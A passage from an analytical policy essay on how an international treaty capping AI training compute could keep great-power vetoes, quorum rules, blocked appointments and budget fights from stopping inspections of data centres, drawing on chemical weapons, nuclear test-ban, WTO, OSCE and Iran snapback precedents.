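No replacement for a blocked monitoring body got into a site against the will of the government that controlled it. States can continue a review by moving it to another organisation, paying for it themselves and pooling their intelligence, but these steps don't secure access to sites. The replacements did best where access mattered least, as in trade appeals, or where the evidence had already left the country, as with the cylinder from Kafr Zeita.

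Evidence of a forbidden training run would probably not last as long as evidence of a chemical attack. Investigators can still use a stored cylinder to implicate an air force after nine years, but a cluster's operator can delete its logs in an afternoon. If a replacement for a blocked monitoring body worked as slowly as the OPCW's team, its findings would come far too late to stop anyone from using the model. They could still help justify penalties if someone had smuggled out good records.

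In the four larger bodies, the blocking state blocked the body's work by letting a mandate expire or a post stay empty, so it never had to vote against a particular inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues is vulnerable to the same tactic, because either the United States or China could reject every candidate for head of the technical body, much as the United States did at the WTO.

The Syrian case also depended on a second forum where the veto did not apply. The September 2025 draft includes a similar forum, a yearly conference with narrower powers, but the November draft does not. The three two-member commissions had no other body to turn to, and no new institution took over from any of them.

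The reasons for blocking varied more than the methods. Russia ended the Syrian investigation just as investigators were blaming a Russian ally, and ended the North Korean Panel after the Panel had begun to report on Russia itself. The United States objected to how the Appellate Body judged cases in general. Russia halted New START inspections at least as much because of the war in Ukraine as because of anything at its missile bases. These cases fit the earlier argument that a block is weak evidence of cheating when honest states also have reasons to block.

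### How often blocking happens

These cases cannot show how often states block monitoring bodies, because they were chosen because blocking occurred. The North Korean Panel was renewed 14 times before a renewal failed. That suggests a failure rate of about one in 15, but the rate for such panels in general is probably lower, since the Panel would not have been chosen as an example if it had survived. A fair estimate would have to count every renewal, appointment and inspection request at many bodies, including the great majority that are now forgotten. It would also have to count private threats and requests that states were afraid to make, which do not appear in voting records.

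The sample is also narrow because Russia blocked the monitoring body in six of the seven cases and the United States in the seventh. China abstained each time Russia vetoed the Syrian and North Korean renewals, voted against the OPCW's new team in 2018, and helped found the interim arrangement for trade appeals. None of these actions concerned inspectors at a site in China, so they are a poor guide to how China would use a veto over visits to its own data centres.

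## The case for giving great powers a veto

Blocking did so much damage in these cases that the drafters of a compute agreement might want to give no state a veto. The argument for giving the great powers one anyway runs as follows:

1. An agreement on training compute fails without the United States and China.
2. Neither country will join a body that can act against it over its objection.
3. An agreement with vetoes restrains AI development more than no agreement would.
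4. Drafters should therefore accept the vetoes.

A verification body can act against a member by inspecting a data centre or by imposing sanctions. A government that would never accept sanctions over its objection might still accept inspections.

### An agreement without the United States or China

The United States and China host most frontier AI development, so an agreement that left out either one would restrain other countries but not a leading developer. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

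The supply of chips depends on a few companies, including TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. A coalition of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore slow China down without its consent, as American export controls already try to do. But it could not count the chips China already has or find out what they are computing. A coalition without the United States would be weaker still, because American companies design most of the chips and run many of the largest data centres. A limit that has to last for years therefore probably needs both the United States and China.

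### The veto at San Francisco

The founding of the United Nations is the usual evidence that great powers insist on a veto. In its predecessor, the League of Nations, most decisions needed the agreement of every member present, including the state under discussion. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) recounts how Japan, after invading Manchuria in 1931, vetoed a resolution against itself and later left the League. The United States never joined the League. The League expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, and Stalin cited the expulsion when he demanded a broad veto in the United Nations.

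The founders of the UN concluded that the League of Nations had too many vetoes and was too weak without the great powers. At San Francisco in 1945, they gave only five states a veto on the Security Council. A speaker in the UN General Assembly later said the choice had been between a Charter with a veto and no Charter. James quotes the jurist Richard Goldstone, who had "no question" that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China would have stayed out without a veto.

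James argues that the scope of the veto was open until the last days of the San Francisco conference. The Soviet Union wanted a veto even over what the Security Council could discuss, but dropped this demand in June 1945. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, though it may vote on sanctions and military force. The great powers would probably not have joined without a veto, but they bargained over what it covered.

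### The Baruch Plan

A year later the United States tried to remove the veto for one subject, atomic energy. It was the only country with atomic bombs, and the UN had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control them. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal thought that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the committee left out punishment for violations to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

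Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan, restored punishment to it. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or wilfully interfering with its work. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. His main reason was that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which he thought left too little time for a long debate. A compute agreement would leave far less time, since even a fairly small cluster can finish a forbidden run in a week or two.

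The order of the steps favoured the United States. A survey of uranium supplies, including Soviet ones, would come near the start, but the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system was working. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process with little loss.

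Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with his own plan. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. In October Baruch announced that the United States would sign no atomic agreement that included a veto, according to *United States’ Stand*, a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. On 31 December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan never took effect.

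### Why the Soviet Union refused

The Soviet Union had good reason to fear majority votes. Most UN members were politically closer to the United States, and a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any control organisation to be American in practice. Andrei Vyshinsky, a Soviet delegate, later called the proposed agency a trust that the United States would dominate through its reliable majority, according to an official report in the National Library of New Zealand.

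The Soviet leaders had other reasons to refuse. Inspectors might have located Soviet plants for an American attack, which some American generals were openly recommending. Foreign visitors might also have weakened the regime. Stalin had already started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Department of Energy reports that in October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference or control.

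Historians divide the blame for the Baruch Plan's failure differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) stresses that Stalin was close to having a bomb and would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that Oppenheimer also thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but that he called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He criticised American leaders for working through UN forums instead of approaching the Soviet leadership directly. One historian has suggested that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

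Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more causes than were needed to produce it. By mid-1946, they write, the American government had given up hope of an agreement, and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. In their view, success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or Stalin's death in 1945. They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and that this is a single case.

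If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that the veto was strategically irrelevant, the Baruch Plan is weaker evidence for giving great powers a veto than it seems. The Soviet Union did refuse a body that could punish it over its objection, but it would probably have refused the same body with a veto. The clause abolishing the veto may still have done harm, because Baruch told the American public that it was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

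Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences between atomic energy and AI. Today's great powers know more about each other and have fewer directly opposed interests, which should make agreement easier. But private companies develop most AI, and outsiders can verify its development less easily than nuclear tests. Extra bombs also add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while the strategic value of AI has no obvious limit. A government may therefore be even less willing to let other states halt its AI projects than Stalin was to let them halt the Soviet bomb program.

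The blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful authority. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is an example of this limited approach, since it inspects nuclear sites but does not own them.

### Treaties that great powers joined without a veto

All five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no single state can veto a challenge inspection, even on its own territory. So great powers do sometimes join a body that can act against them over their objection.

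This concession was easier to make than one on AI would be. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, so inspections threatened little that either still valued. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no great power had to admit one. The American law that implements the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Refusing would probably break the treaty, but the law shows that a great power without a vote to block inspectors may still plan to refuse them entry.

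The convention also leaves the harshest penalties to the Security Council, where the five permanent members do have vetoes. The claim that neither country will join without a veto is therefore fairly convincing for a veto over punishment, but doubtful for one over inspections.

### Partial restraint and false assurance

An agreement can restrain its members even if one of them can block a review. The Soviet Union eventually tore down its illegal radar, for example, and Russia probably kept to its warhead limit in 2023 despite refusing inspections. Under a compute agreement, members would still declare their data centres, and routine monitoring would continue unless a member stopped it. The other members also learn something from an open veto, though how much depends on how often honest states use theirs.

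The danger is that members slow down because they rely on a check that will fail when they need it. One example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, while the United States had already ended its own. After an outbreak of anthrax near a Soviet military laboratory in 1979, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused it.

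Whether an agreement with vetoes is better than none depends on how likely this kind of deception is and how much harm it would do. Gan's illustrative payoffs were 2.5 if both countries comply, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 for a country that complies while its rival secretly advances. If q is the probability of a secret advance, complying under the agreement is better than a race when

2.5(1 − q) + 0.6q > 1.0

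This holds for any q below 79%, so even an unreliable agreement would be worth having. But 0.6 may be far too high a value for a country that has lost a race to superintelligence. If losing were worth −5, the agreement would be worth having only if q were below 20%. A right to block also increases q, because it makes cheating more worthwhile.

The United States and China could limit the harm from a veto by staying ready to restart training, though this would use some of the resources the agreement was meant to save. A country without their satellites and laboratories would have few ways to protect itself if a veto stopped the inspectors.

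### Countries outside the council

Those countries also object that they would have to follow rules they could not enforce. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, makes a similar complaint about the dialogue and incident channel that the two powers agreed on in September 2026. It argues that the channel may prevent misunderstandings between them but provides no verification for anyone else, and that the dialogue could grow into an attempt to set rules for everyone. It says India should exploit the rivalry and help define terms such as "capability threshold" before the US and China settle the meaning alone.

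Small states said much the same about the Security Council. A 1947 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand condemns the veto as an application of "the false and pagan principle that might is right". It still accepts the veto as a stop-gap and concedes that nothing better may be possible for now.

Scher and colleagues reply that a small council decides faster and can adapt the rules more easily. The League of Nations, with up to 15 vetoes in its Council and 58 in its Assembly, is a good example of why vetoes should be limited. But outside states could have other rights that wouldn't slow decisions down, such as receiving every inspection report and asking the technical body to examine a site.

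Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join a coalition led by the United States and China, drawn by security and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, pushed by sanctions. That might produce enough signatures, but a government that joined under pressure and never saw the evidence would have less reason to report what it knew about hidden chips, and the coalition would need such reports to find smaller sites.

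### A veto over facts and a veto over punishment

A compromise would let the great powers veto punishment but not fact-finding. Even if the suspected state objected, inspectors could enter a suspected site and report to all members, but the council could not order sanctions against the United States or China without that country's consent.

The case for tolerating a veto over punishment is that it prevents less than it seems to. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, argued in 1946 that if a state broke a treaty in force, the others could respond as they liked, up to declaring war, so a veto would be meaningless. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought Baruch was fighting over the wrong issue. A UN vote could not have made the Soviet Union accept a penalty that other states were unwilling to impose themselves.

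Vetoing fact-finding is different from vetoing penalties, because other states need the facts to respond at all. In the earlier example, a suspected state lost 20 multiplied by its apparent probability of guilt, and cheating was worthwhile when many honest states also blocked inspections. If inspectors could prove the violation, that probability would rise to 100% and the loss to 20, even if the cheating state vetoed every formal penalty. With an 80% chance that someone becomes suspicious in the first place, the expected loss would be 16, more than the gain of 10 from cheating. Protecting only the fact-finding from vetoes would then be enough to deter cheating, assuming that inspectors find the evidence and that other states act on it, for instance by cutting off chips.

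Baruch's side would answer that retaliation by individual states is too slow and uncertain. A state deciding whether to cheat may hope that its trading partners will hesitate to retaliate, but it has less hope of escaping a penalty fixed in the treaty. The right to retaliate alone against a great power is also worth very little to small states.

Great powers also have an argument for a veto over fact-finding. In June 1945 the four governments that sponsored the San Francisco conference issued a joint statement on voting, which Papers Past's *Voting Procedure* reproduces. They argued that the veto should cover investigations because an investigation can begin a chain of events that ends in enforcement. Once inspectors publish proof of a violation, a government may find it very hard to resist demands for punishment. Inspections can also expose secrets unrelated to compliance, and a later veto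 over sanctions does not undo that harm.

The Soviet Union used this power in September 1946 to veto a commission to investigate a complaint by Soviet Ukraine against Greece. In 1948 nine of the Security Council's 11 members wanted a subcommittee to hear evidence on the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. They argued that setting one up was a procedural decision, which could not be vetoed. The United Nations' *Article 27* records that the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal to treat the decision as procedural, and then vetoed the subcommittee. A treaty that protects fact-finding would therefore have to list the decisions that cannot be vetoed and bar vetoes in disputes about what belongs on the list.

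Yet between those two vetoes, the Soviet Union accepted in principle that inspectors' work should not be subject to a veto. TIME's *Veto?* reports that Vyshinsky had at first insisted on a veto over their daily activities. On 4 December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told a UN committee that the unanimity rule "has no relevance to the work of control" and that obstructing inspectors would violate the Security Council's decision. Papers Past's *Russia Seeking Unanimity* reports that the British delegate welcomed this as an important concession. Ten days later the General Assembly unanimously backed an inspection system with no veto over its operations. President Truman's report to Congress (Truman Library, 1947) praised this agreement but noted that the problem of enforcement remained.

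It is hard to say how sincere the concession was. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin had personally approved the idea of special inspection bodies in November, and that Molotov suggested it after the Americans had attacked the Soviet proposals for lacking international control. Stalin may never have wanted an agreement, and he gave up nothing by making the promise because no inspectors existed.

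Molotov also kept a veto over creating the system. The Security Council would have set the inspectors' rules by unanimous agreement of its permanent members, so the Soviet Union could have insisted on rules that kept inspectors away from anything important. The United States or China could do the same in negotiations over a compute agreement. Giving up the veto over inspections would then mean little unless the treaty specified which sites inspectors could enter, how soon, and what they could examine.

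## Voting rules that make blocking harder

A state without a veto can still block an inspection if enough other members side with it. How many it needs depends on the number of votes the treaty requires for a decision and the default outcome it sets if that number isn't reached.

If an inspection needs k votes in favour from a council of n members, any n − k + 1 members can block it by voting against, abstaining or not attending. If the inspection instead goes ahead unless s members vote to stop it, at least s members must attend and vote against it to block it. For example, in a council of 41 with a three-quarters threshold (31 votes), 11 members could block an inspection that needed approval, whereas 31 would have to vote against one that went ahead by default.

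### Two treaties with opposite defaults

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The member sends its request to the council and the head of the technical body at the same time, and preparations begin once the head has checked that the request is in order. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes three-quarters of all its 41 members, and they may do it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Weak evidence is not a permitted reason. The suspected state therefore has at most 12 hours to find 31 votes, and the inspectors can travel in the meantime because the article forbids the council to delay them while it deliberates.

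The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires its council to decide on an inspection request within 96 hours, and an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members vote for it (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). The council would have 51 members, so no single state could veto an inspection, but 22 together could block one. These rules are untested because the treaty enters into force only when all 44 states on a list have ratified it, which lets any one of them hold up the whole system. Several, including the United States and China, have not ratified.

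Once inspectors arrive, the default differs by step. They send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless 26 council members vote within 72 hours to end it. 26 members must also approve any drilling or a stay longer than 60 days. If the team proposes to finish early, the inspection ends unless 34 members vote to continue it. The council must therefore approve the start and the more intrusive steps, but work under way continues if the council is deadlocked. A compute agreement could copy this by letting inspectors finish a chip count by default but requiring a vote before they read a company's training code.

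The test-ban treaty's inspection timetable would be too slow for small clusters. Inspectors have up to six days from the request to reach the country, and 5,000 chips can pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about that time.

### Rulings and missions without consensus

Before the WTO existed, a government that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling against it. *Arrested Norm Development* reports that the European Economic Community admitted in 1988 that the veto might seem "illogical". Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), a panel's ruling takes effect within 60 days unless the loser appeals or the members reject it by consensus. The winner can prevent that consensus by attending the meeting and objecting, so rejection is almost impossible.

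The same reversed consensus governs the creation of a panel and the permission to retaliate. In principle, a complainant can therefore go from accusation to penalty without winning a vote, whereas the United States needed three separate decisions in its favor in the case of the hall in China. The WTO text also defines consensus so that a member can prevent it only by attending and formally objecting.

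The OSCE's exception to its consensus rule covers human rights. Under its *Moscow mechanism* (1991), a state first asks another to invite a mission of experts. If no mission exists after ten days, six states together can send one. Ten states can send one without asking first if they see a particularly serious threat. The target state may name one of the experts within six days. If its expert and the requesting states' expert cannot agree on a third within another eight days, an official appoints one. The target has no vote, and because the requesting states pay, it cannot block the mission by withholding money. Nor can it do so by refusing to nominate an expert.

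The OSCE's members, then including the Soviet Union, adopted this rule by consensus. Russia now dismisses the mechanism as illegitimate, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Correcting Russia's false claims about the OSCE* (2026). Governments probably find it easier to give up a veto before they know who the first target will be, which is a reason to settle a compute agreement's inspection rule early.

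### The smallest group that can block

The table assumes that every council member may vote. It includes the two AI drafts for comparison.

| Decision | What it takes | Default | Smallest blocking group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | 31 of 41 to stop it | Goes ahead | 31 |
| Test ban: start of an inspection | 30 of 51 to approve | No inspection | 22 |
| Test ban: continuing after the first report | 26 of 51 to stop it | Continues | 26 |
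| Test ban: drilling | 26 of 51 to approve | No drilling | 26 |
| WTO: panel ruling, if nobody appeals | Consensus to reject it | Takes effect | All members present |
| WTO: new appeal judge | Consensus to appoint | Post stays empty | 1 |
| OSCE: mission in a serious case | 10 of 57 to request it | No mission | 48 |
| September 2025 AI draft: challenge inspection | 8 of 15 to approve, with 10 present | No inspection | 8, or 6 by staying away |
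| November 2025 AI draft: challenge inspection | Both members | No inspection | 1 |

The quorum in Article III of the September draft weakens an otherwise reasonable rule. The five permanent members need three elected members to join them to vote down an inspection, but only one to join them in staying away to prevent a quorum. A quorum usually protects absent members from a decision made by a few others, but an inspection already needs eight votes, so the quorum adds no protection here. Drafters could drop it for inspections. They could also let an inspection go ahead unless eight members vote to stop it. Blocking would still take eight members, but each would have to do it openly.

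The OPCW's 2018 vote on identifying the attackers in Syria gives some idea of how these rules would perform. 82 states voted in favour, 24 voted against and 46 did neither. If the chemical weapons council had split in the same proportions over an inspection, six or seven members would have voted to stop it, far short of the 31 needed. In the test-ban council, 27 or 28 members would have voted in favour, too few to approve the inspection, although supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one. The 15-member AI council would have approved it with exactly the eight votes required. Governments might have split differently over an inspection, because the 2018 vote concerned a new investigative power rather than a visit to one named site. But the vote shows how many of them prefer not to take sides against a great power's ally, and their abstentions can block an inspection under a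 rule that counts them as votes against.

### Leaving the suspected state out of the vote

Both security treaties bar the accuser and the suspected state from voting on an inspection, though the test-ban treaty lets them take part in the debate. The effect of this rule depends on whether an inspection goes ahead by default, and in one of the treaties the rule slightly helps the suspected state.

When the accuser and the suspect both have seats, the chemical weapons rule takes away a vote the suspect would have used to stop the inspection. The suspect then needs the votes of 31 of the other 39 members, instead of 30. Under the test-ban rule, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour, so the suspect's abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The accuser, however, loses a vote in favour. The suspect therefore needs 20 other members to withhold their support, instead of the 21 it would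 need if both states could vote.

Under the September AI draft, barring the suspect from voting would change nothing by itself, because *Article X* would still require the same eight votes. Barring the suspect makes a large difference only where one vote can decide the outcome. Under a consensus rule, it removes the suspect's veto, although an ally on the council keeps its own. On a council of two, it would leave the accuser to decide alone.

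### A right that nobody has used

Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are about as hard to block as inspections can be, yet no member appears to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. The United States has accused other members of violations, and Cuba has accused the United States, but neither requested an inspection. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France, three of the convention's most powerful members, bombed several Syrian sites without requesting a challenge inspection, which Russia could not have vetoed. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested one instead of bombing, and it questions the choice of one of the targets.

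An accuser may keep quiet because the request must include the information behind the suspicion, which may reveal how good a satellite is or put an informant in danger. Another reason, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, is fear of the suspect's great-power patron.

The accuser also has to worry that inspectors will find nothing. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a rival has cheated, and that inspectors would have a 60% chance of finding proof if it had. If they find nothing, the probability of guilt falls only to 48%, but the rival will announce that the inspection has cleared it, and the accuser will find it harder to get support next time. This may be less of a deterrent in a compute agreement, since chips are easier to find than washed-away traces of a chemical. If inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting a violation, finding nothing would reduce the probability of guilt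 to about 10%, so the accuser would learn that it was probably wrong.

Finally, members have less confrontational options. They can ask for clarification, which the suspected state has ten days to provide, or arrange a visit by consent. OPCW (2026) describes such a visit to a Syrian military base that held undeclared items. The two sides had postponed it in 2025 because the area was unsafe. On 4 January 2026, Syria's new government supplied the information needed for a safe visit, and the inspectors arrived 23 days later, on 27 January. Such a visit works only if the government cooperates and preserves the evidence until inspectors arrive, as the OPCW had advised Syria to do. A 23-day wait would be long enough for two forbidden training runs at a hall with 3,000 chips.

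The right to request an inspection can deter cheating even if nobody uses it. Some governments may have given up plans for chemical weapons because they feared an inspection, and no record would show it. But the right did not deter the Syrian government, and nobody used it there either. Deterrence can also fail when members habitually don't request reviews. In the earlier model, an ally gained from cheating when its protector blocked 60% of reviews. It gains just as much if suspicious members request a review only 40% of the time, even if nobody blocks any.

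States have been much more willing to use the Moscow Mechanism. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *OSCE Moscow Mechanism Report* (2026) counts six uses over Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion. In the latest, 41 states invoked it on 14 May 2026 over Russia's treatment of Ukrainian children, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Понад 40 країн ОБСЄ задіяли Московський механізм*. Three experts reported in July that Russia was militarising and indoctrinating these children as state policy, and that this may amount to a crime against humanity (summarised in Babel's *Московський механізм ОБСЄ визнав, що мілітаризація Росією українських дітей*).

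The need for ten sponsors may be part of the reason states have used the mechanism, since it is harder to retaliate against 41 governments than against one. A compute agreement could likewise let a group of members make a request jointly, or let certain instrument readings trigger an inspection without any member having to make an accusation. The comparison is imperfect because most of the states that used the mechanism had already broken with Russia over the war and had little left to lose. Russia also cooperated with none of the six missions, so ten states can obtain a report this way, but they cannot get the experts into territory Russia controls.

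### When the blocking moves to appointments

A state that cannot vote down an inspection may still be able to block the appointment of the people who would carry it out. The United States could not veto WTO rulings, so it blocked the appointment of judges who would hear appeals.

The WTO's drafters guarded against blocked appointments for panels but not for appeal judges. If the parties cannot agree on panelists within 20 days, either party can ask the WTO's director-general to appoint them, and the panel is complete within another ten days. For appeal judges, the text requires only that vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", and WTO members fill them by consensus.

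Arms control treaties have a milder version of the same gap between blocking an inspection and blocking an appointment. Under the chemical weapons treaty, it takes 31 council members to block an inspection but only 14 to block the recommendation of a new director-general, which needs two-thirds of all council members. On the test-ban treaty's council, it takes 22 members to block an inspection and 18 to block the recommendation. In the September AI draft, six members can prevent the appointment of a head. Members have reason to block the appointment because, under the two treaties, the director-general processes inspection requests and chooses the inspectors.

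The simplest protection is a holdover clause, which keeps an official in post until a successor arrives. It has to be in the treaty from the start. When the WTO's appeal judges tried to improvise one by finishing cases after their terms had ended, the Office of the US Trade Representative condemned this as a violation of the rules on appointments. A holdover clause also lets a member that likes a weak director keep her for years by rejecting every successor. Having someone else make the appointment when the usual process fails, as the WTO does for panels and the OSCE for its third expert, avoids this, though governments will then put pressure on whoever makes it.

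Objections to individual inspectors also need a limit. Under the Moscow Mechanism, each state may list up to six experts, and any other state may object to at most two on each list. If the lists are full, a state that uses all its objections still leaves two-thirds of the experts available. The September AI draft lets the inspected state reject as many inspectors as it likes, and a similar cap would fix most of that problem.

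### Money and thresholds

An automatic budget can only partly protect an organisation, as the OSCE's finances show. Its members agreed on a budget for 2021 and then failed to agree on another for five years. Monthly interim budgets, frozen at the 2021 level, kept the organisation running, but inflation reduced what they could buy (Vindobona, *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit*, 2026). At 4% inflation, a frozen budget loses about 18% of its value in five years. A compute agreement's verification body would fall behind faster if the number of chips to check kept growing.

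The deadlock over the OSCE's budget ended in March 2026. The United States had threatened to leave unless the OSCE cut its budget by more than 10%, and the members agreed to a cut of about that size, which eliminated more than 100 of about 2,000 jobs (Reuters' *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years*). Russia took part in the decision even though it owed the organisation almost €22 million at the end of 2025, according to the Ukrainian mission, as reported in LB.ua's *В ОБСЄ вперше за пять років погодили річний бюджет* (2026).

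In November Russia also joined the consensus on the OSCE's 2027 budget. Its envoy said the drafters had taken Russia's comments into account and that spending on the OSCE's humanitarian institutions, which Russia accuses of political activity, would stay at the 2026 level (TASS's *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026)). If he is right about the reason, Russia used its veto over the whole budget to restrain the parts of the organisation it disliked most. Six days later, the members still had no chair for 2027. Switzerland's foreign minister, who holds the post this year, warned that the organisation would be paralysed without one (Report's *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026)).

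Drafters of a compute agreement could do better than a frozen budget. If the members fail to agree, last year's budget could continue with automatic increases for inflation and for the number of declared chips. Longer budgets would also give members fewer occasions to block. If each budget has an independent 10% chance of failing, annual budgets have a 65% chance of at least one failure in ten years, and five-year budgets 19%. (A five-year budget is a bigger prize, so the chance of a fight over it is probably higher than 10%.)

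These voting rules don't help if a large contributor stops paying. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a member that owes two full years of contributions normally loses its vote, according to the official text on the CTBTO's website. A state that has given up on the organisation may not mind losing its vote, and if it supplied half the money, the technical body would still have to dismiss half its inspectors. A reserve worth two years of spending, which members pay into when they join, would keep the inspectors at work until the penalty took effect.

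Compute thresholds need their own voting rule, since a member that blocks an update keeps dangerous training legal. The test-ban treaty's procedure for technical changes is a useful model. If the council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the change goes to the next session of the conference, where two-thirds of those voting can adopt it. One state can therefore delay a change but not defeat it. However, the council may take 90 days to make its recommendation, and a change normally enters into force 180 days after approval, so even an unopposed update could take about a year. During that year, better algorithms might cut the compute needed for the same capability threefold. The 30-day emergency changes in the AI drafts would cover the delay only if they stayed in force until the vote.

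### Protecting honest states from harassment

Rules that make inspections harder to stop also make them easier to abuse. Suppose the United States requested a chemical weapons inspection in China on flimsy grounds, and both had seats on the council. Neither could vote on whether to stop the inspection. The group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States, has ten of the 41 seats. If its other nine members refused to stop the inspection, only 30 votes would be left, one short of the 31 required. A single bloc could therefore force an inspection that every other voting member thought abusive.

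Treaties limit the damage mainly through managed access, which lets the inspected state shield things unrelated to the suspected violation. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in another way. The test-ban treaty forbids states to use this right to hide a violation and requires inspectors to begin with the least intrusive methods. The inspectors' report then records how much access they got. In a data centre, the operator might cover the screens and close the room where it stores its models. Inspectors could still count the chips, check a sample of serial numbers, and measure the power going into the closed room. This would address many of the fears that lead honest states to block reviews, though a state with a military project in the same building might still refuse.

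The other safeguard is a penalty for abuse. If the test-ban council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations, suspend the accuser's right to request inspections, or bar the accuser from the council for a time. The chemical weapons council can only consider whether an abusive accuser should bear some of the cost. Neither treaty penalizes an accuser merely because inspectors found nothing, which is wise because states are already reluctant to request inspections.

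Some of the test-ban treaty's safeguards would work poorly in an AI agreement. Inspection requests under that treaty must rest on data from its monitoring network or from national technical means, which excludes rumours and planted informants. The same rule in an AI agreement could exclude the best evidence of a hidden data hall, which might be an engineer's word. Article X of the September AI draft protects whistleblowers for that reason. Members can also harass one another without requesting an inspection. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* warns that vexatious requests could exploit the treaty's clarification stage, where members question each other about suspicious events. A suspect might do the same to its accuser, but this could not delay an inspection because the council's 96-hour deadline would keep running.

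On a council of two, no voting rule can prevent both blocking and harassment. If an inspection needs both votes, the suspect can always block it, and if stopping one needs both votes, the accuser can inspect whatever it likes. New START avoided the problem by allowing up to 18 inspections a year without a vote. The November AI draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, and it could guarantee some of them, for example ten a year that the other side may not refuse. An accuser with only ten guaranteed visits would have reason to use them on its strongest suspicions. Russia eventually stopped the New START inspections by closing its sites, but the United States could at least accuse it of breaking the treaty, which would not have been possible after a lawful veto.

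## Automatic triggers and penalties that need no vote

New START allowed inspections without a vote. Drafters can go further by having a set event, such as a formal complaint, an odd meter reading or the expiry of a licence, automatically start an inspection or a penalty. A state could then block the inspection or penalty only by winning enough votes against it, as with chemical weapons inspections. The best test of this approach so far is the mechanism that restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 over the objections of Russia and China.

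### How the Iran snapback worked

From 2006 the UN Security Council imposed a series of sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme in a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. In return, the Security Council lifted the sanctions through Resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously. If Iran later broke the deal, however, Russia or China could veto any new sanctions. The deal therefore included a snapback, a rule under which suspended sanctions return unless members vote to keep them suspended. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes the steps:

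1. A participant that thinks Iran has seriously failed to keep its commitments takes the matter to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council, and a 30-day clock starts.
3. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Security Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote.
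4. Unless the Security Council adopts such a resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions return.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto. Because the vote was on continuing the sanctions relief, a veto could only help bring the sanctions back. Russia could have blocked new sanctions alone, but to keep the old ones from returning, it would have needed eight other members to vote with it and no veto from the United States, Britain, France or China.

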